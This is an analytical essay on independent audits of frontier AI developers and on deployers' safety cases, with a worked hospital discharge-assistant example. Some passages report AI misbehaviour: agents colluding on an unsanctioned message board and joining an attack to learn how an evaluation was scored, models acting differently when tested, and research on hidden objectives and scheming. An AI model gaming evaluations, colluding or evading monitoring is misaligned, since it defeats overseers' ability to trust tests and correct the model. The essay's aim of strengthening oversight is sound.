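Interviews give a better idea of how doubt can slow a particular project. In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers (Bank of England, 2026). Participants described cautious risk departments, which check decisions made elsewhere in the firm and may delay AI projects. These departments traditionally want to understand how a model turns its inputs into outputs, which is not practical for the most complex models. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence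 Consortium minutes* (2026), limited transparency from outside providers makes this harder. Negotiations with AI providers were also slow because some did not know what regulated firms need for compliance, and several participants wanted minimum standards for providers.

An audit could help with some of these delays by giving a risk department evidence it cannot collect itself, but it would not help with others that participants mentioned, such as data protection assessments and different rules in different countries. Participants also disagreed about whether the risk departments were too cautious. If their caution is justified, some of the delay prevents bad deployments, and premise 1 concerns only worthwhile deployments.

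None of these surveys covers companies that run power grids or water systems. The closest evidence comes from defence and security, where errors can also have severe consequences. Researchers at Imperial College London found that buyers in these sectors want AI assurance partly to check providers' claims. They also found that confusion about what is on offer, barriers to sharing information and slow procurement limit demand. Grid operators may face similar problems, but their equipment, regulators and budgets differ, so premise 1 remains largely untested for critical infrastructure.

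### What low demand for assurance means

If missing assurance were a serious obstacle, one would expect deployers to try to buy it. But Pratt writes in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that demand for external assurance is low. Pratt works for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups and promotes assurance. In a March 2026 study, the organisation gives four reasons for the low demand: regulators have not made clear what they expect, few organisations know what independent assurance can offer, companies worry about exposing proprietary systems, and they know little about the risks of new systems. At a workshop it helped run in Glasgow that month, 52 per cent of attendees called low demand one of the biggest gaps in the field.

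Official figures for AI assurance cover much more than independent audits, which can make the market look healthier. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that more than 524 companies supplied AI assurance in the UK and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But it also notes that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market. The underlying research, DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), counted 225 AI developers among the 524 suppliers and only 84 specialised assurance companies. Much of what the companies sell is advice, training and software tools, so the £1.01 billion is a poor measure of spending on independent audits, especially audits of frontier developers.

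Low demand could mean that buyers do not value audits or that the audits on offer are not worth buying, and there is some evidence for each. DSIT's research found that most users of assurance wanted to protect their reputations, and might not appreciate its other benefits. People will not pay for a service if they have never heard of it or of the danger it addresses, and only 35 per cent of the UK business leaders surveyed were familiar with red-teaming, although 94 per cent were familiar with compliance audits.

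On the other hand, many participants in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Industry temperature check* (2022) preferred third-party assurance tools and services to internal ones for their impartiality, but worried about inconsistent quality and wanted an official way to recognise good providers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's account of the 2025 roadmap, the UK's national accreditation body has still not accredited any existing AI assurance certification. A buyer that cannot tell a strict auditor from a lax one has good reason not to pay much for an audit. DSIT also found that demand was most developed in risk-sensitive sectors such as finance and pharmaceuticals, which suggests that some buyers do value assurance.

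Even a good audit might attract few buyers. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, the economic analysis behind DSIT's figures, lists positive externalities, or benefits to people who did not pay, among the causes of weak demand. If one hospital paid $1 million for an audit of a developer and the results became public, every other hospital could use them for free. Each hospital would prefer to wait for another to pay, even if the audit were worth far more than $1 million to all of them together. A hospital also cannot force a developer to open its records to an auditor. Low spending by deployers is therefore weak evidence that frontier audits would be useless to them.

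It does make a purely voluntary market less likely to grow by itself. According to the Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, demand comes from regulation, liability or market expectations. When the Glasgow organisers asked which policies would do most to increase demand, 46 per cent of the 76 respondents chose legislation, the most popular answer. However, a law can create demand for certificates without making anyone more willing to use AI, so a rise in audits would not confirm premise 1.

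### How to test the premise

Surveys record the reasons people give for their decisions, which may not be the real ones. A hospital manager who can't afford an AI system may cite patient safety because it sounds more respectable, while one who distrusts the system may blame the budget to avoid an argument. Even if safety is a real concern, resolving it might not lead to deployment if the hospital still can't connect the system to its records.

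Comparing organisations that use audited models with those that do not would not solve the problem either. According to DSIT's research, organisations that use more AI tend to buy more assurance, so audits and deployment could rise together even if audits had no effect on deployment.

A better study would compare similar organisations that become subject to audits at different times. Suppose a regulator required audits for AI used in lending, starting with half of the banks. If the share of banks using AI for lending rose from 30 to 45 per cent in that half, and from 30 to 40 per cent among the banks still waiting, 10 of the 15 points would probably have come without audits, leaving an estimated effect of 5 points. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If keen banks could volunteer to go first, the estimate would probably be too high, so the regulator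 should choose the order at random.

Britain may soon be able to do something similar. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) recommends a voluntary scheme in which assessors would certify AI providers against agreed standards. Regulators might then accept the certificates as evidence of basic due diligence, so that each firm would not have to send the provider its own questionnaire. Regulators could let a randomly chosen half of interested firms use certificates this way for the first year, and compare how quickly the two halves approved new uses of AI. But all the firms could read the certificates, so the comparison would measure the benefit of less paperwork and clearer regulatory acceptance, not the effect of better information about safety.

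To measure that effect, researchers could give hospital purchasing committees the same file on an AI system and randomly choose which committees also get an audit report. They could offer a third group free integration with the hospital's records instead, to show whether missing assurance or integration is the bigger obstacle. Erlei and colleagues' experiment with accuracy labels used a similar method, but with individuals instead of committees.

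Such a trial would have to be large. If 40 per cent of committees would buy the system without an audit report and 50 per cent would buy it with one, researchers would need nearly 400 committees in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need fewer if each committee judged several systems. Some of the systems should have serious faults that the auditors have found, because a useful audit report would make committees less likely to buy the faulty ones.

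## What makes an audit believable

A hospital that reads a favourable audit report cannot repeat the auditor's work, so it has to judge the report partly by the conditions under which the auditor worked. The auditor should be independent of the developer, see the relevant evidence, know how to use it and be free to publish the result. Someone else should also check the auditor's work. When one of these conditions is missing, weak developers are more likely to pass, although the report may look just as thorough.

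### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may pass weak safeguards to avoid losing the contract. The best evidence of how much damage this can do comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that could pollute heavily had to commission an audit every year, and each hired its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, that randomly assigned 473 plants either to keep this system or to try an alternative.

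In the other group, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a step known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 per cent did. At least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit therefore passed, a false-pass rate of about 88 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. If that reduction applied equally to plants over the particulate limit, their false-pass rate would fall to about 18 per cent. In the earlier example of a deployer choosing a developer, a drop from 80 to 20 per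 cent was enough to turn a harmful audit into a useful one.

Plants under the new system also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so incompetence does not seem to explain the false reports. But the new system introduced several changes at once, including random assignment, central payment and back-checks, so the study cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

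Some of these reforms would be hard to copy in AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney twice, but there is no agreed way to measure how safe a developer is. Random assignment also needs more qualified auditors than exist today. Central payment would be easier. Developers could pay into a fund run by a third party, and some of the money could pay a second team to repeat a sample of each auditor's tests.

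Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from selling it other services, so a strict audit could have cost Arthur Andersen both sources of income. Readers of an AI audit should therefore check who chose and paid the auditor, what else the auditor sells to the developer, and whether the developer can replace it after a bad report.

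An evaluator's social and ideological ties matter as well as its financial ones. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. An evaluator who worries about catastrophe seems more likely to be too strict than too lenient, though friendships with a developer's staff could make them more lenient. Even if the criticism is unfair, it could stop some officials and investors from believing a sound report.

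### What the auditor can see

An auditor can be independent and still miss a fraud if the company controls the evidence. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 when €1.9 billion that it had reported as cash in Asian bank accounts turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for about a decade. For several years, EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without confirming the balances directly with the bank that supposedly held the money.

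Outside evaluators of AI have often seen only part of what they were evaluating too, though usually no fraud was involved. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that they mostly tested models remotely and after the developer had added safeguards. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the refusal may show only that a safeguard worked, not what a thief could do with a stolen copy after removing the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

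Evaluators have also tended to start work late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version before release could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside developers.

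METR's investigation at OpenAI supports the conclusion anyway, because it found things that nobody could have discovered by testing a public product. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation they were taking.

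Google never saw the questions in AVERI's encrypted test of Gemini, which removed one cause of false passes. But AVERI could not see Google's incident records or how Google uses its models internally.

An audit report should list what the auditor asked for and did not get, because that is the easiest way for a reader to spot poor access. It should also identify the exact versions tested and who picked any samples. If the developer picked the samples, finding no problems in them is much weaker evidence about the rest of the material.

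### Whether the auditor could have found the problem

An unskilled auditor may honestly report finding no evidence of danger in a dangerous model. One way to measure skill is to plant a fault and see who finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams three days to investigate it. Three teams worked out the objective. The fourth, which could query the model but not inspect its internals or training data, did not. Four teams are too few to estimate how often auditors would pass a faulty model, and these teams knew to look for something suspicious. Still, a deployer would learn more from an auditor's record on tests like this than from a list of qualifications.

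Finding faults in a company takes different skills from finding faults in a model. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine internal controls and evidence. Neither group can necessarily do the other's job. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments have focused mostly on what models can do and comparatively little on how companies manage risk. A favourable report from machine-learning researchers may therefore be good evidence about a model's abilities but poor evidence about whether managers act on warnings.

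Even skilled evaluators have trouble designing tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Transluce's August experiment suggested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore less reassuring, though bad behaviour is still just as worrying. If an audit would otherwise pass 20 per cent of weak developers, and a quarter of those it would have failed also passed because their models behaved better under test, the false-pass rate would double to 40 per cent.

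Auditors can reduce this problem by studying records of ordinary use as well as test results. A reader should check whether the auditor did this, and whether the report gives evidence that the auditor's methods can catch a known fault.

### What the auditor may publish

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they fear that findings could reveal trade secrets. Some control is reasonable, since immediately publishing a way to steal a model would help thieves. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication. Computer security researchers often give companies about 90 days for this. A delay does little harm if the eventual report still describes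 the original problem, although a bank that signs a contract during the delay will not know about the problem.

The power to suppress a report is more dangerous. Suppose a weak developer can commission three audits in private and publish only the best one. If each audit has a 20 per cent chance of passing the developer, and the auditors err independently, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. The published report could be honest, and a reader would see nothing wrong with it. A public register could prevent this if auditors had to record each audit before starting work.

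Readers can usually see where a report has been redacted, but they may not be able to tell whether the redactions hide an embarrassing failure or instructions for making a weapon. An auditor should therefore be free to state whether the redacted material affects the conclusion.

### Who checks the auditors

After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and restricted the other services these firms could sell to their audit clients. The board's staff estimated that 46 per cent of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2023 had at least one significant deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, and an audit with a deficiency can still reach the right conclusion. Even so, the figure suggests that licences and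 detailed standards do not guarantee careful work, and that without inspections, readers of those audits would not have known about the deficiencies.

No comparable body inspects frontier AI auditors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. They understand the technology better than most legislators and could probably agree on standards faster. But they would be setting the standards for their own audits, and even a competent, honest auditor will pass a weak developer if the standard is lenient.

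A narrow standard can have the same effect. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) notes that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Readers of a frontier audit should find out who wrote the standard, what it leaves out, and whether anyone who can penalise the auditor has reviewed the auditor's work.

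### The White House accord and the first named auditors

Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

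The companies have since agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their controls, according to Stan. An auditor could therefore start work before a company has decided what standard its controls must meet, and the company will write that standard itself.

Desai complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the accord's promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is assessing, or limit the audit to a few minor risks, and customers could mistake the favourable report for a general endorsement. Desai's assurance firm would probably gain if the accord required accreditation, but the complaint is still sound, because the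 promise of an independent auditor means little without some test of independence.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and finds that claim plausible.

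The pilots focus on alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. This should bring METR closer to addressing the question about training that its August investigation had to leave out. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

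Goodfire's role is less like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which is some evidence that it values its independence, but a company has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it.

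These are serious investigations of important risks, but they would leave many of a power company's questions unanswered. They are not designed to find out how easily a foreign intelligence service could steal a model, or whether customers receive the version that OpenAI tested. OpenAI could plausibly keep its promise to the White House without anyone auditing either of these.

### What the law requires

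Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the requirement does not begin until 2028. Developers often release several models in a year, so an annual audit may describe a model that many customers no longer use. The audit could stay relevant longer if it focused on the company's procedures, which change more slowly.

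California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Developers must also describe how they use outside evaluators, but they do not have to commission an annual audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. These rules help an auditor compare what a company promised with what it did. However, a bank in New York cannot assume that an independent auditor has checked a developer just because the developer complies with state law.

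The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice asks for independent external evaluation, with exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Like the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, these experts would not be chosen by the company they examine. But the Commission might use this power only occasionally, and a deployer might not see the results.

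### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to place outside evaluators inside frontier companies would address the problem of access more directly than any of these laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged on 12 September to give evaluators "employee-level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilots as much more restrictive than the pledge, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI is running them voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

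The table sets out the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which covers six weeks of work from early December.

| Condition | What the agreement provides | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace | OpenAI approves the staff, and a follow-up needs its agreement |
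| Access | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents | OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more |
| Freedom to publish | Transluce has editorial control and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
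| Oversight | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report and can hear disputes | Customers and investors do not see the full report |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly answers the objection that embedding would let OpenAI remove whatever embarrasses it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of the pilot.

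Apollo has less freedom to report what employees tell it. It cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it could also keep an important warning out of the report if no document supports it. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, which would give readers good reason to be less confident.

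The other main objection is capture, where evaluators come to share the interests of the company they are supposed to judge. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk, because the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and some of the officials responsible for assessing the aircraft did not know. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who did this certification work reported feeling undue pressure.

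Embedded AI evaluators are in a stronger position because they work for another organisation and can publish under their own name. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But an evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, though the details are not final. A harsh report might make OpenAI less generous with access. Transluce may well publish one anyway, but readers would have less reason to worry if someone other than OpenAI decided whether it could return.

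The safeguards in these agreements therefore protect better against redaction than against capture. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. They may be right that the pilots should not count as full audits, but refusing limited access would leave outsiders knowing even less. The most useful test will be whether the reports contain findings that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private.

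### Whether developers act on the findings

Publishing a problem does not mean that anyone will fix it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 findings about frontier models, of which 211 were adverse and concerned a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. It classed 179 of these as significant risks, and for 154 of them (86 per cent) it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

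Developers may have quietly fixed some of the 86 per cent of problems that were counted as having no response. The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific fix, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding that prompted it. But a hospital using the model could not tell a quiet fix from no fix, so it would have to assume that the risk remained or test for it again.

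Government action was also uncommon. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on policy, and only one case involved binding action. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors reported to a regulator that could punish the worst polluters, and those plants cut their pollution most. More truthful AI audits might do less to change developers' behaviour if no regulator or major customer reacts to a bad result.

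The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to audit findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. An audit report could list every serious problem from earlier reports, with the developer's response and the result of a fresh test. If a problem appears year after year with no response, a deployer has reason to doubt the developer, even if the latest report is otherwise favourable.

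## What an audit of the developer can show about a particular deployment

Suppose a skilled and independent auditor examines a developer, publishes everything and finds no serious problem. A hospital that buys the developer's model could still harm patients with it, because the risk also depends on the hospital's records system, its patients and the staff who will act on the model's answers, none of which the auditor has seen. The hospital therefore also needs a deployment assessment of its own installation.

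### How a correct audit can mislead a deployer

Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about something larger. They use these errors to argue for company-wide audits, but a deployer can make them too.

The system the auditor examined may have stronger safeguards than the one a customer deploys. A bank, for example, might buy a variant for fraud investigators, with weaker filters so that it will discuss how criminals launder money. A favourable audit of the developer's public chatbot is poor evidence about whether a dishonest employee could misuse the bank's variant.

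The configuration may also change after the audit. A power company might start with an assistant that reads alarms and suggests what an engineer should check. If the company later lets the assistant operate switches, a mistake that would have produced a bad suggestion could cut power to a whole district. The risk would have grown even though the model was still the one the auditor examined, and the developer might not know.

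A deployment can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe on its own. Suppose a doctor moves a patient from one blood thinner to another, but the records system takes a few hours to remove the old drug from the medication list. An assistant that accurately summarises the list during that time will tell the patient to take both drugs, which could cause serious bleeding. Testing the model alone would not reveal this fault, because the model's summary matches the list it was given.

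Finally, a developer may protect against one kind of attack and neglect another. A water company might confirm that its connection to the model is encrypted and that only authorised staff can log in. Neither precaution helps if an intruder gets into the developer's training systems and tampers with the model. This danger is realistic, since Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

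A company-wide audit of the developer would help the bank and the water company, because the auditor could examine the customised variant and the training systems. It would do little about the power company's switches or the hospital's slow medication list, which belong to the customers' own systems.

### Splitting the argument between developer and deployer

Safety engineers can build an argument from parts that different organisations supply. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) describes assurance cases made of modules, whose claims include guarantees and the assumptions behind them. A developer might guarantee that a named version of its model resists a certain kind of attack, assuming that customers leave the filters on. An auditor would check that guarantee. A hospital using the model could then cite the guarantee in its own safety case, but it would have to show that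 the filters are on in its installation and supply evidence for any claims the guarantee does not cover.

The audit is valid only if its assumptions hold, so the hospital must be able to check them. It can check an assumption that it is using a particular version with the standard filters, but not one that it is using the model "responsibly", unless somebody defines the word.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. For example, a hospital could test its AI assistant for months and still not know whether an intruder had tampered with the underlying model before delivery.

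At present, developers rarely provide the half of the argument that deployers need from them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) explored what happens when a customer tries to reuse a safety case written for another purpose. They invented RobotCorp, a company that wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which work alongside people. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its models could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against the people they are supposed to serve. For 12 weeks, a team of four played RobotCorp's safety experts and decision-makers.

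They could not reuse Google DeepMind's case unchanged, because it covered deployment inside Google and relied on assumptions about Google's own oversight, which RobotCorp did not have. Its threshold for harm was also too high for RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. A $500 million loss would be consistent with Google DeepMind's claim but 50 times RobotCorp's limit.

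The team first narrowed the proposal from general use across RobotCorp to coding by the product team, and added controls around the agent. It still lacked enough evidence to approve deployment, so it instead considered whether RobotCorp should invest in developing the controls and collecting more evidence. RobotCorp is fictional, so the exercise cannot show how dangerous such an agent would be. But it does show that a claim that is true for a developer can be nearly useless to the developer's customer.

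Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish safety cases designed for customers to build on. Developers may hesitate, because they cannot foresee every use and a customer might sue over a guarantee that proved false. Narrow guarantees with explicit conditions would reduce the risk of a lawsuit, but would leave the customer with more to prove.

### An assistant that drafts discharge instructions

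Patients leaving hospital need to know which medicines to take, when to come back and which symptoms need urgent attention. *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* cites research in which up to 88 per cent of discharge instructions were not readable by the patients they were meant for.

Language models can make discharge summaries easier to read, but they can also introduce new errors. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* reports that a model lowered summaries from a college reading level to that of a 15- or 16-year-old, still above the recommended level of an 11- or 12-year-old. It also warns that simplifying such complex text may remove critical information. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* reports that up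 to 18 per cent of the discharge materials from earlier models contained potentially harmful inaccuracies, and that newer models have reduced the risk.

A hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year might want an AI assistant to read each patient's record and draft discharge instructions, which a nurse would check before the patient leaves. The table sorts the main claims in the hospital's safety case by the evidence that could support them.

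| Claim | Main evidence | What could make it untrue |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital is using the model version that the auditor examined | Developer audit | An update or a customised variant |
| The developer protects the model from tampering | Developer audit | A breach, or a new data centre with weaker security |
| The developer warns customers about changes and serious faults | Developer audit | A new policy, or staff who ignore the old one |
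| Drafts include every medicine change, appointment and warning sign | Local testing | A new model or a new records template |
| Drafts add nothing false | Local testing | A new model or different instructions to it |
| Patients understand what they have to do | Local testing | More patients who speak another language |
| Nurses catch most serious errors | Local testing, then monitoring | Heavier workloads or growing trust in the assistant |
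| Serious errors stay as rare as they were in testing | Monitoring | Any change in the patients, the staff or the system |

The developer audit supports claims about things the hospital cannot inspect. The level of the audit matters because an AAL-1 auditor would take the developer's word that the tested model is the one in service. Public scores for guessing can help the hospital choose a supplier, but the hospital would still have to measure the rate of false statements in discharge instructions, because that rate depends on its own records.

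Local testing should cover the whole system, including the slow medication list, and not only the model's response to tidy sample records. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* focuses on the two kinds of error the hospital would most need to look for. An omission leaves out something from the record that the patient needs for safe care, and a hallucination adds clinical information the record does not support. The researchers did not estimate how often either happened because errors were hard to label reliably. The hospital would face the same difficulty, so it should have two clinicians judge the same drafts independently and see how often they disagree.

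Some claims can be true on the first day and become false later. Nurses may read every draft closely at first, then start approving them at a glance after months without seeing a mistake. To check for this, the hospital could occasionally plant an error in a draft, make sure the error cannot reach the patient, and record whether the nurse notices. The hospital should also decide in advance what error rate would make it switch the assistant off, because that decision will be harder once wards depend on the assistant.

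### How many clean trials the hospital would need

Suppose the hospital tests *n* drafts and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that would make a clean run only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

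*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The hospital therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a serious error to show that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 drafts. The table shows the error rates that smaller tests could not rule out.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a year that the bound would allow in 20,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
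| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

If a clinician needs five minutes to check a draft, 30,000 trials would take 2,500 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work. One serious error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even an assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would have only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without an error.

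Having nurses check the drafts can reduce the number of trials needed. If nurses catch nine out of ten serious errors, the hospital can show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 drafts reach patients with a serious error by showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain one before review. That takes only 3,000 trials with no serious errors. But if the nurses' attention slips and they catch only half, the same trials show only that the rate reaching patients is below 1 in 2,000.

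The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but AI errors tend to cluster. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and recorded which wrong answers could seriously harm a patient. Without reference material, the models made high-risk errors 12 per cent of the time on average across all the questions, but between 53 and 97 per cent of the time on each of the 15 most dangerous questions.

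A hospital can't get 30,000 independent trials by running the same 200 patient records 150 times each. Suppose the assistant always mishandles a combination of drugs that 1 patient in 5,000 takes. There is a 96 per cent chance that none of 200 randomly chosen records would include that combination, in which case the hospital would miss the problem however often it repeated the test.

A large test can also miss problems if its cases do not resemble real use. If 3,000 clean trials include only 30 patients with kidney failure, the bound for patients like them is about 10 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. If the hospital tested only complete records in English, it would have no statistical evidence about incomplete records or other languages. It would do better to sample recent discharges at random, add cases from high-risk groups, and calculate a separate bound for each group.

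### What happens when the developer updates the model

Strictly speaking, an update resets *n* to zero, because the clean trials were run on a different system. The old results are still useful if the new model behaves like the old one, but the hospital would need evidence that it does.

This limits what the hospital can learn from its own experience. If the developer updates the model every three months, the hospital will produce about 5,000 drafts between updates. Even if every draft were perfect, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3/5,000, or about 1 in 1,700. Six similar hospitals could pool their results to reach 30,000 drafts, but by then the next update would be arriving.

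The hospital could ask the developer to keep the old version available. This would preserve the evidence, but also any faults the update was meant to fix, and few developers will maintain an old model forever.

Good records of which evidence depends on what can reduce the work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes explicit contracts between the parts of a system, so that replacing a model would mean redoing only the evidence that the change affects. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly proposes reusable modules and a pattern for systems that keep changing. In the discharge example, the hospital could keep its evidence that the records system sends the right patient's file. But omissions and hallucinations depend directly on the model, so the hospital would have to collect new evidence about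 them, which is the most expensive kind.

A cheaper check would be to run both versions on a few hundred recent records and have clinicians compare the results. They might find that the new model writes shorter drafts and leaves out warning signs. A few hundred records are too few to show that an error affecting 1 patient in 10,000 has become twice as common, so the hospital should also introduce the new version gradually and watch it closely.

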